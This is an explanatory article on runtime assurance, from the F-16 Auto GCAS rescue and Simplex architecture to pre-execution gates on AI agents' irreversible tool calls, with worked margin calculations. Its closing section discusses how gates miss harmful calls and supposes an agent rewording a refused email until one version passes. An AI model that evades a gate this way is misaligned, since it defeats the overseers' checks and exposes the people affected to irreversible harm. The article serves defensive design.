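# Recoverability margins and pre-execution gates: checking AI actions that cannot be undone

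## What is runtime assurance, and why would AI agents need something like it?

Runtime assurance is a method for running a machine safely when nobody can prove in advance that its main controller is safe. The main controller stays in charge while a second, much simpler system checks at short intervals whether a rescue is still possible. The second system takes over when a rescue is about to become impossible. Engineers use the method in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and walking robots. In several papers from 2026, researchers ask whether a similar method could supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text.

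### The F-16 rescue of May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in his F-16 over the Arizona desert while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, first "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet came out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

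According to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), Auto GCAS began the recovery at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. The U.S. Air Force's *Point of recovery*, a caption to the cockpit footage, states that the engine was in full afterburner during the descent. Auto GCAS cannot control the throttle, The Aviationist notes, so it had to pull out at the power setting the pilot had left. This was the system's fourth confirmed save. *Auto GCAS*, by the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has since put the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved.

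The pilot here was the primary controller, the capable but unverified component that normally gives the commands. The monitor was software that repeatedly predicted where an automatic recovery would take the jet and compared that path with a map of the terrain. The backup controller, which is simpler and trusted, was the recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has no other manoeuvre. Engineers can verify one fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots took to it because it matched their training.

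The cockpit warning and the instructor had both detected the danger well before Auto GCAS acted, but neither could correct the aircraft's path. Runtime assurance differs from an alarm because it has the authority to replace a command. It also doesn't need a model of how the primary controller works. Auto GCAS would have performed the same roll and pull if a disoriented pilot or a faulty autopilot had been flying the same path.

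A monitor can let a harmful action through, which is a missed detection, or stop a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The designers of one collision-avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

The rescue also had to start while recovery was still possible. The constraint set is all the states that break no safety rule right now. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the system inside the constraint set for good. An F-16 in a steep dive a few hundred feet up is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it has left the recoverable set because it can no longer roll and pull up in time. The recoverability margin is the distance or time left before the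 aircraft leaves the recoverable set. Engineers compute it either by mapping the set beforehand or by simulating the recovery in flight, as Auto GCAS does. Because the monitor checks at intervals, the margin has to last longer than the time between checks, called the control period.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which came out of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. Its original purpose, as set out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), was to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping. The paper describes a research department that had found a way to raise a plant's yield and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control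 code had left the company, and the last attempt to change that code had brought the whole process down.

Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system. Simplex instead allows two different controllers side by side and lets the new one run only while it keeps the plant within safe limits. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited audiences to put bugs into the control program while it ran. They reported that audiences could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

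The design has since settled into a standard form. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes an advanced controller (the primary controller), a baseline controller (the backup) and a decision module (the monitor). Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the physical system is in danger of leaving its safe region before the next check.

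Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a slow program that she has proved correct and a fast one too complicated to prove anything about. She can still use the fast one inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, alter or delete any, and then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

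Flight control is harder to check because there is often no such test for a single command, such as moving a control surface by two degrees at a given instant. Sha argues that it is enough to establish that the aircraft will still be within the range of states the backup can handle after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside that range and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the much older 747. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older one can stabilise.

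Simplex is attractive largely because it makes verification easier. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is typically intractable for sophisticated controllers. Simplex requires the proof only for the small parts of the system. Hobbs and colleagues add that this proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes.

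The guarantee is only as good as the backup controller. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many papers for assuming, without proof, that the baseline controller is verified and the switching logic is correct. Without that proof, they note, the architecture loses every guarantee it was meant to give. The checker also needs to be checked, and the Simplex approach is to keep it simple. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a runtime assurance system adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target. They advise against using one where a simple controller would do the whole job.

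### Learned controllers

Machine learning made verification harder. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, which cannot cover every possible case, as Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* notes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme called Assured Autonomy to address the problem, as Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported.

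DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme page explains why assurance needs to continue during operation. Existing safety standards mostly assumed a human in the loop, and also that a system stops learning after deployment. Learned components broke the second assumption and threatened the first, and the techniques behind them lacked mathematical guarantees of correctness. The programme aimed for "continual assurance", in which designers would vouch for a system provisionally before deployment, and monitoring during operation would update that judgement as the system and its surroundings changed. DARPA gave priority to military vehicles and planned to publish the resulting design tools.

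Researchers also adapted Simplex itself. The survey *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) traces this work to the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural-network controller with a verified baseline. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a runtime layer that limits what a learned controller may do without trying to make the controller itself fully verifiable.

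### Agents, tool calls and gates

A language model is also a capable component that nobody can verify, and an agent gives it something to control. For example, an agent that does office work for a small firm may edit files, pay invoices and email customers. The owner asks it to update the price list, pay a supplier's bill and tell customers about the new prices.

The model cannot do any of these things by itself. It produces a tool call, which is a request that names a tool, such as one for sending email, and supplies the details, such as the recipients and the text. Other software, called a runtime, has to carry out the request. *Agentao* (2026) presents one such runtime. The runtime collects the model's proposed calls, puts them into a standard form, checks permissions, dispatches the calls that pass, and turns the results into text for the model to read before its next move.

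The permission check is a gate, which is a check that a tool call must pass before it runs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives a rule for where gates belong, "validators before actuators". In that design, the software compares each plan and each tool's inputs with the required format, the preconditions and the firm's policy before the tool runs. If a check fails, the agent switches to a conservative default, such as monitoring only or asking a person.

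In Simplex terms, the language model is the primary controller and the gate roughly corresponds to the monitor. The roll and pull has a much less obvious counterpart.

### Why an email is not like a dive

The F-16's dive lasted only seconds, but the jet was still recoverable during that time, so its monitor could intervene. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that treats AI agents the same way. It adds each event it observes to a record of everything the agent has done, then checks that record against the safety rules. If the agent has broken a rule, the monitor pauses it, rolls the action back or calls for help.

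This works well for the price list if somebody kept yesterday's copy. If the agent pays the supplier twice, the supplier may return the second payment. That is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect without exactly restoring the earlier state, since the firm was short of the money in the meantime. But suppose the email to customers contains one customer's account details. By the time the monitor detects this, the details are already in other people's inboxes, and pausing the agent can only prevent further emails. Sending the email was an irreversible action, meaning that nobody available can restore its effects or adequately compensate for them.

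So the check has to come before the action, which makes the check harder than it may seem. Auto GCAS didn't have to assess whether the student's turn was a good idea, because it could let him fly badly as long as a recovery remained possible. A gate on the email tool has no later chance to intervene, so it has to assess the email itself. Sha's sorting wrapper also had to check the result itself, but that was easy because a single pass through a list shows whether it is in order. Some properties of a tool call are as easy to test, such as whether the recipient is on the customer list or the invoice is under £500. Others are harder, such as whether the invoice is genuine or the customer ought to receive this message.

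Papers that apply runtime assurance to language models mostly acknowledge that its formal guarantees do not fully carry over. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents want to make to cloud infrastructure, and contrasts it with shields, which keep continuously running controllers from breaking formal rules. The gate can enforce its approval procedure strictly, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense remains "probabilistic and calibration-dependent". *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give in industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted component and an independent check, but explicitly does not claim the formal guarantees that come with a verified backup.

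The missing interval and the missing backup seem to be bigger obstacles to applying runtime assurance to AI agents than the way agents fail. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the transfer "non-trivial" and leaves it as an open question because agents fail through faulty probabilistic reasoning, not broken hardware or explicit logic errors. That explanation seems slightly off, since Simplex never depended on why the primary controller failed, and an unconscious pilot is neither a hardware fault nor a logic error.

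Software can have a kind of margin, however, and Sha and colleagues defined it in 1995. For a continuous quantity, the margin is a distance, like the distance to the edge of a cliff. For a system that moves in discrete steps, it is the smallest number of hazardous states the system must pass through between normal operation and harm. Their example is the child-proof cap on a medicine bottle, which a person must push down to open. By that count, an agent with direct access to the mail server has a margin of zero. If its emails wait in an outbox for ten minutes, the margin is one. A bad email can then be recovered until the commit point, the moment a held effect reaches the outside world, but somebody still has to notice it within the ten minutes.

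## How does a vehicle keep enough margin to recover?

To hand control to the backup in time, the monitor must estimate at every check how much room the backup would use. For a car braking in a straight line, a simple physics formula gives the answer. No such formula exists for a fighter jet near a mountain, so Auto GCAS relies on simulation.

### What makes a state recoverable

Hobbs and colleagues explain the difference between the constraint set and the recoverable set with the example of a car driving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is in the constraint set. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and stopping in two feet would take a deceleration of more than 160 times gravity. No car's brakes can do that, so the car is outside the recoverable set.

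The recoverable set depends on the backup as well as on the rule. If the car's brakes wear, the set shrinks even though the wall hasn't moved. From any state inside the set, the backup keeps the vehicle inside it, a property control theorists call forward invariance. The viability kernel is the largest such set that any controller could achieve within the vehicle's physical limits. A particular backup often achieves a smaller set, since it may be a single fixed manoeuvre.

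Hobbs and colleagues work out the car's case exactly, using a model in which the controller sets the acceleration directly. Engineers call this a double integrator, because integrating acceleration twice gives position. In the model, x₁ is the car's position counted from the wall, so a car two units short of the wall has x₁ = −2. Its velocity towards the wall is x₂. The command u is an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). While the car is approaching the wall, the test for recoverability uses the quantity

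h = −2x₁ − x₂²

and the car is recoverable if h is zero or more. The formula is only a stopping distance in disguise. A car at speed x₂ that slows at a rate of 1 needs x₂²/2 to stop, and it has −x₁ left. Requiring the second to be at least as large as the first, and doubling both sides, gives h ≥ 0. Two units from the wall, the highest safe speed is 2. Half a unit away, it is 1. If the car is standing still or moving away, h is simply −x₁, which checks that it is on the right side of the wall.

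While the car approaches the wall, its margin h changes at a rate of −2x₂(1 + u). This rate is zero under full braking and negative under any other command, including coasting and gentle braking. The car therefore can't regain any margin until it has stopped.

### Mapping the set or simulating the rescue

Engineers can compute the recoverable set before the vehicle moves, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is inside it, as the formula for h does for the car. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic method for systems with linear equations. An optimisation program produces both the backup controller and an ellipsoid of recoverable states, and the monitor hands over to the backup controller when the vehicle nears the ellipsoid's surface.

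Such maps are hard to make for complicated vehicles. Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods scale badly with the number of variables and often produce a set much smaller than the true one. A monitor that uses a set that is too small is safe but interferes too often.

Alternatively, the vehicle can simulate the backup in real time from its present state. If the simulated path breaks no rule, the state is recoverable. This method requires only one path rather than a map of every possible state, and it works better in changing surroundings because engineers can update the simulation instead of recomputing the set. But small errors in the model or the sensors can grow along the path, so a long recovery is harder to predict than a short one.

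A simulation covers only a limited time, but the vehicle has to stay safe afterwards. The simulated path therefore has to finish in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, which Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set. For example, a car can stop at the roadside, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. The two methods can be combined, since mapping a larger backup set in advance allows a shorter simulation.

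### Switching to the backup and back

In the simplest design, the backup takes over when h falls to or below a small positive number ε. Equation 23 in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has this inequality reversed, so the backup engages when h is ε or more. A controller that followed it literally would brake the car on the open road and release the brakes near the wall. The next equation, for simulated rescues, has the same error. The surrounding text and later algorithms make the intended direction clear.

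The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as h rises above ε, and the primary controller keeps commanding full throttle, the car can switch rapidly between full throttle and full braking. This wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Some systems instead keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

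Another way to avoid flicker is to adjust the command instead of replacing it. An active set invariance filter picks the command closest to the one the primary controller requested, subject to a limit on how fast h may fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero. Suppose the designer lets h fall at a rate no greater than its current value. A car two units from the wall at speed 1 has h = 3, and the filter cuts a request for full throttle to half throttle. When the car is one unit from the wall at the same speed, h is 1 and the filter changes the same request to half braking.

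The Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can upload code to drive a swarm of small robots, uses such a filter to prevent collisions. Its operators can't verify every visitor's program, but they don't need to because the filter works on the robots' commands.

### How much room one control period uses

The number ε must be large enough to cover what can happen before the next check. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. Its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s², its maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds.

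If the car brakes immediately, it needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. A monitor that waited for the gap to shrink to 33.3 metres would often be too late, because the primary controller can make things worse during the tenth of a second between checks. In the worst case, it would accelerate as hard as possible, and the car would cover 2.0 metres, reach 20.3 metres per second and need another 34.3 metres to stop, for a total of 36.4 metres.

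So if the gap is larger than 36.4 metres, no command can make the car unrecoverable before the next check, and the monitor can pass any command without inspecting it.

Closer than that, the monitor has to brake or start inspecting commands. In the inspection Abdi and colleagues describe, the monitor works out what would happen if the primary controller kept control for one more period and the backup then took over. With a gap of 36 metres, coasting for one period is acceptable because it needs 35.3 metres in total, and so is any acceleration up to just under 2 m/s², but full acceleration is not. If the monitor doesn't look at the command, this car therefore needs about three metres more road, which seems a small drawback given that the monitor doesn't have to understand the primary controller at all.

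The general formula for the gap is

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, a the greatest acceleration, b the braking rate and T the time that may pass before the brakes bite. So far T has been just the control period. In a real car the sensor reading may be 0.05 seconds old when the monitor uses it, and the brakes may take 0.15 seconds to respond. T then grows to 0.3 seconds and the gap to 42.5 metres. A wet road matters even more. If the brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 6, the car needs 78.9 metres, and a monitor that still assumes a dry road will let it drive out of the recoverable set without raising any objection.

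Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used a theorem prover to check switching rules of this kind for drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. Their general proof has three parts. First, the system must start in a safe state. Second, the drone must stay safe while the untrusted controller is flying, and it must be in a state the backup can handle whenever the monitor's condition fails. Third, the backup must keep the drone safe from any such state.

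In one of their examples, two drones fly towards each other between tall buildings and the backup sidesteps. The untrusted controller may keep control while the distance ahead is more than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V each drone's top speed, τ the longest time between checks and A the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by D, and the drones approach each other at up to 2V during that time and during the wait for the next check. The rule assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except a speed limit. Another example, in which one drone follows another, has a formula that can't be right as printed, because the required gap gets smaller as the checks get further apart. The slip may be only in the paper, since the machine-checked proofs are in separate files.

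All of this assumes that the monitor can detect the wall. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a driverless-car monitor with a simple laser-based obstacle detector. Earlier work had proved that the detector will find any obstacle above a certain height, which rises with distance. The range at which detection is certain sets the car's provably safe top speed. In the example above, a range of 42.5 metres would allow at most 20 metres per second. The earlier version of the monitor could intervene only by bringing the car to a full stop, which made it overcautious. The new version first sends the machine-learning system the constraint that its plan would break and requests another plan. If the second plan also fails, the monitor overrides it.

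The computer running the monitor can also crash, so Abdi and colleagues have the backup write its command to the actuators first in every cycle. The primary controller computes its command next, and the monitor replaces the backup's command only if the new one passes. If the monitor never finishes, the safe command is already in place. If a crash stops the backup, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer, and engineers have to show beforehand that the restart and the backup's calculation will both finish before the deadline.

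### How late should a rescue start?

Doubling every gap would make a braking monitor safer, but people would soon stop wanting to ride in the car. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same problem with pilots who fly close to the ground on purpose.

They measured margin as "time available", which is zero if the recovery starts so late that the aircraft would just scrape the ground, and increases as the recovery starts earlier. Time available is shorter than the time until a crash, because the recovery manoeuvre itself takes time. Air Combat Command's figure for the 2016 rescue, that the unconscious student had less than four seconds to live, is a time until a crash.

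To find out how early an automatic recovery could start without being a nuisance, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. The pilots triggered the recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated its timing, its aggressiveness and their own anxiety. The researchers derived the 1.5-second criterion from these runs. An automatic recovery that started with less than 1.5 seconds available counted as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

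The 1.5 seconds is therefore a maximum margin, though one might expect a safety standard to set a minimum. The requirement not to hit the ground sets the minimum, with buffers added to the terrain map. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, too late for an unaided pilot but enough for a computer. A conscious pilot can still help. The first one the system saved pulled seven g instead of the automatic five and levelled out 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the aircraft would have levelled out under the system alone.

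Too generous a margin made earlier systems warn pilots unnecessarily. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that flying a working aircraft into the ground was still the Air Force's leading cause of aircraft losses after a decade of work on the problem. It identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

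In the requirements, "do not interfere" came before "prevent collisions", largely because a system can't prevent collisions if pilots have switched it off. The pilot can interrupt the recovery, turn the system off, or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying. The system doesn't activate during landings.

"Do no harm" came first because the backup is itself dangerous. It can roll a fighter jet and pull hard on the controls, so a fault in the navigation unit could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays off if a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. The pilot then has less protection, but a competent pilot is normally in control. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm because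 people can take the stairs, and failing to detect somebody in the doorway is much worse.

The F-16's fixed roll and pull suits an agile aircraft. A related system that prevents mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres. In *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, Gahan (2019) tested a ground-collision avoidance system with several escape paths for less agile aircraft. With a choice of manoeuvres, the monitor can wait until only one still works and then use it. This keeps interference low but gives engineers more manoeuvres to verify.

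### When nobody has verified the backup

The systems described so far rely on a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. The backup can be any program, including a neural network, and it can even be wrong.

At each step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup proposes a sequence that starts with that command and continues with a plan for staying safe. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the system could follow it and then repeat its last command forever without breaking a rule, the monitor stores it and executes the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the sequence it stored earlier. It can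 return control to the primary controller as soon as a new sequence passes.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence, and the monitor only replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. After the system follows a safe sequence for one step, the remainder is also safe. The system is therefore safe at every step, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof assumes a correct monitor, an accurate model and a safe sequence to begin with, such as staying at rest or flying in circles.

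A monitor that rejected every command would satisfy that theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about when the monitor doesn't interfere. The primary controller's commands always run if it proposes only recoverable ones, the backup finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. A poor backup can make the monitor override the primary controller more often, but it can't make the system unsafe.

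Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers had made both controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. The monitor fell back on a stored sequence ten times, and every robot reached its target. The closest any two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

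The other test used simulated F-16s that had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which had been designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and changed their routes less. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed again, and under Black-Box Simplex the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

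The closest pair in that last test passed 1,500.5 feet apart, half a foot more than the limit. That margin is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model is exact, but a real aircraft would need a limit that allows for gusts and sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues show how to add such an allowance for the robots by having the monitor track every position each robot might reach instead of a single path. Tracking these positions for seven robots took about two milliseconds.

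Computing time could be a bigger problem for the aircraft. A laptop simulated one F-16 at 55 times real-time speed. If it simulated 15 in turn, it would run at less than four times real-time speed, giving about seven seconds of look-ahead in each two-second decision interval. More processors would help. A late answer wouldn't endanger the aircraft, because they would continue on the stored sequence.

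### Slowing down to gain margin

A ground vehicle can also slow down without stopping. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft that Collins Aerospace developed under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images and guides the steering. A monitor can leave the speed unchanged, order the aircraft to slow, or halt it.

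A slower aircraft needs less room to stop. Slowing also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the monitor's estimate to become more certain. The aircraft can then often continue without stopping, and the designers also wanted to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

The monitor can estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three ways, none of which uses the neural network. The preferred method adds up velocity readings from GPS. The second, which finds the painted line with conventional image processing, corrects the GPS estimate and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate. If both are unavailable, the third uses measured accelerations, starting from the last good position. A separate check tests whether the current camera image resembles the network's training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume after slowing or halting.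 Software tools used formal specifications to generate the component that chooses between the estimates and the one that decides whether to slow or halt, with proofs that both are correct.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One network trained only on morning images had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to taxi at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. In the second, it ordered the aircraft to slow or halt when the aircraft was predicted to stray too far from the centreline. He gives no number of runs, distances from the centreline or rate of unnecessary stops, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

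Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network they supervise. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS can independently check the aircraft's position and braking is a simple way to make it safe.

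## What changes when one action can end the chance of recovery?

A braking monitor can ignore the primary controller's commands while the road ahead is long enough that no command could use up the remaining distance before the next check. Engineers can write the same condition for any system that has a recoverable set, which is the set of states it can still recover from. The condition is that no single action can take the system out of that set before the next check. An agent that can send any email to anyone never meets this condition, because it could always send an email that does irreversible harm.

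### Comparing the margin with the largest possible step

Let d(x) be the distance from the current state x to the edge of the recoverable set. Let M be the farthest that any permitted command can move the system in one control period. If

d(x) > M

then the system will still be in the recoverable set at the next check, whatever the primary controller does, and the monitor can pass the command without inspecting it. If d(x) is M or less, the monitor has to hand control to the backup or predict what the command would do.

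Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, applied this comparison to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, because the pavement is 2 metres wide. They simulated almost 1.2 million recoveries and concluded that the backup would keep the robot within 0.681 metres of the path from any recoverable state. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the robot moves at most 0.05 metres in one control period, so they subtracted this and set the switch at 0.631 metres.

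Jäger and colleagues then tested the design in simulation, using a primary controller they had deliberately undertrained. On its own, this controller strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path. With the monitor, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres, inside the 1-metre limit but well beyond 0.681 metres. They attribute the excess to the track's sharp corners, which their earlier simulations had not covered. One control period accounts for only 0.05 metres, so most of the error came from the estimate of what the backup could do.

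M can also vary with the state, since a slow vehicle can't lose much margin in one period. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, supervise groups of robots using a safety function h, like the one for the car approaching a wall. They calculate how fast the worst command would lower h, multiply that rate by the control period, and switch to the backup when h is smaller than the result. As written, this rule can slightly underestimate the loss, because the rate can increase during the period. A car two units from the wall at speed 1 initially loses margin at a rate of 4 under full throttle. Over 0.1 time units, the rule allows for a loss of 0.4, but the car loses 0.42.

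The comparison also works without distances. In *SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), the monitor computes every state a drone could reach within two control periods under any commands. If any of those states is unsafe, the backup takes over. One period covers the wait until the monitor's next check, and the other the wait until the backup next runs. The safety proof follows much the same steps as NASA's drone proof by Slagel and colleagues.

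Desai and colleagues needed to know every command the primary controller could issue, but they didn't have to prove anything about its code. A drone's motors have physical limits, so engineers can list the possible commands. For an agent, the possible commands include every request its tools will accept.

### A tool call that no margin can cover

Suppose the small firm's agent can send any email to anyone. It could email every customer's account details to a stranger, and that single email would take the firm out of the recoverable set, however well things were going before.

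From any recoverable state x, this email moves the system at least d(x), because the system ends up outside the recoverable set. M is the farthest any permitted command can move the system, so M is at least d(x) in every recoverable state. The condition d(x) > M is therefore never true, and no finite margin is enough. Better backups of the firm's files don't change this.

No agreed measure exists for the distance between two states of a mail server, but the argument doesn't depend on one. In Desai and colleagues' version, the states the system could reach under any possible command always include the one in which the stranger has the details. Their test therefore fails in every state, and the monitor never lets the agent start. Their conditions also require that the backup can eventually bring the system to a region where the primary controller may safely take over, and no such region exists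 while the agent can send this email.

An agent can therefore do useful work only if somebody changes which commands it may issue. The firm can remove the email tool, or put a gate in front of it that predicts what each email will do.

Some calls are dangerous only in certain states. *POLAR* (2026), a gate that searches for a way to reverse each proposed call, scores calls accordingly. It gives a call that is reversible within limits a positive score if those limits hold in the current state, and zero otherwise. It always gives zero to a call with an external side effect.

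*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a mathematical treatment of agents that can cause irreversible harm. Baheri and Wei explain that safety filters for vehicles usually start from a model of how the vehicle moves, and that no such model is available for an agent's surroundings. They instead describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory. They represent irreversible harm as a state that the system can enter but never leave. For each state, a filter lists the types of tool call the agent may make, always including the option to halt and hand over to a person.

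Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s, that any agent could produce while obeying the filter. It follows the rule

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from state s to state s′. V is 1 in the harmful state and 0 after a halt. The rule takes the most dangerous permitted call, adds up the danger of each state it might lead to, and weights each by its probability.

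If a permitted call is certain to cause harm, V is 1 after a single step. If a call instead has a 1% chance of causing harm and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, an agent that makes it 50 times causes harm with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This calculation has no equivalent of a stopping distance. The filter reduces the risk only by removing calls from the list of permitted calls.

Engineers can estimate the probabilities from logs of past work, but they have to list every possible result of each call themselves. The guarantee no longer holds if they miss one, though including extra results only loosens the bound. In one test on a file system, the logs contained no examples of a particular hazard. A simpler method, which treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities, certified its filter as safe, but the filter failed. Baheri and Wei's filter stayed within its bound.

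The description of a call must also include every detail that affects the result. For a file deletion, the path may be enough, and software can easily check whether it leads to a protected directory. For an email, these details include the recipients and the meaning of the text.

### Repeated chances to notice

A vehicle's monitor usually has several chances to detect a danger. Suppose each check misses a dangerous approach with probability 0.1, and the vehicle remains recoverable for five checks. If the checks fail independently, all five miss with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. A gate with the same miss rate checks an irreversible call only once, so it misses with probability 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher.

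These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that the checks miss independently. Auto GCAS compares every predicted path with the same terrain map, so if the map leaves out a hill, every check will miss it. Suppose a shared fault like this defeats all five checks in 1% of dangerous approaches, while the other misses remain independent and each check still misses 10% overall. All five then miss about 1% of the time, a thousand times more often than if all misses were independent. If the checks always failed together, all five would miss 10% of the time, the same as a single check.

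*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measures a similar dependence in a monitor that looks for leaks by AI agents. If each call had independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags clustered in the same episodes. Although these figures are for flags rather than misses, they show that multiplying per-call probabilities can give the wrong answer.

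A firm could put five checks in front of the email tool, and they would be as good as the vehicle's five if they were independent. Running the same language model five times on the same email is unlikely to produce independent checks, because the model may make the same mistake each time. A vehicle's monitor also gets new sensor readings between checks, while the email stays the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises a related concern about robots. If the planner and the model that predicts the results of its plans share an error, the prediction won't reveal it.

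Extra checks also stop more harmless calls. If each check wrongly stops 2% of them and any check can block a call, five independent checks wrongly stop 9.6%.

An agent may also get a harmful action past the gate by retrying, for example by rewording a refused email. If the gate misses each version with an independent probability of 0.1, at least one of four harmful versions gets through with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A fixed list of forbidden calls doesn't have this weakness, since it blocks the same calls every time. In their tests of language models, Baheri and Wei allowed retries after a refusal and halted the episode at the fourth refusal in a row. The retries didn't weaken their bound.

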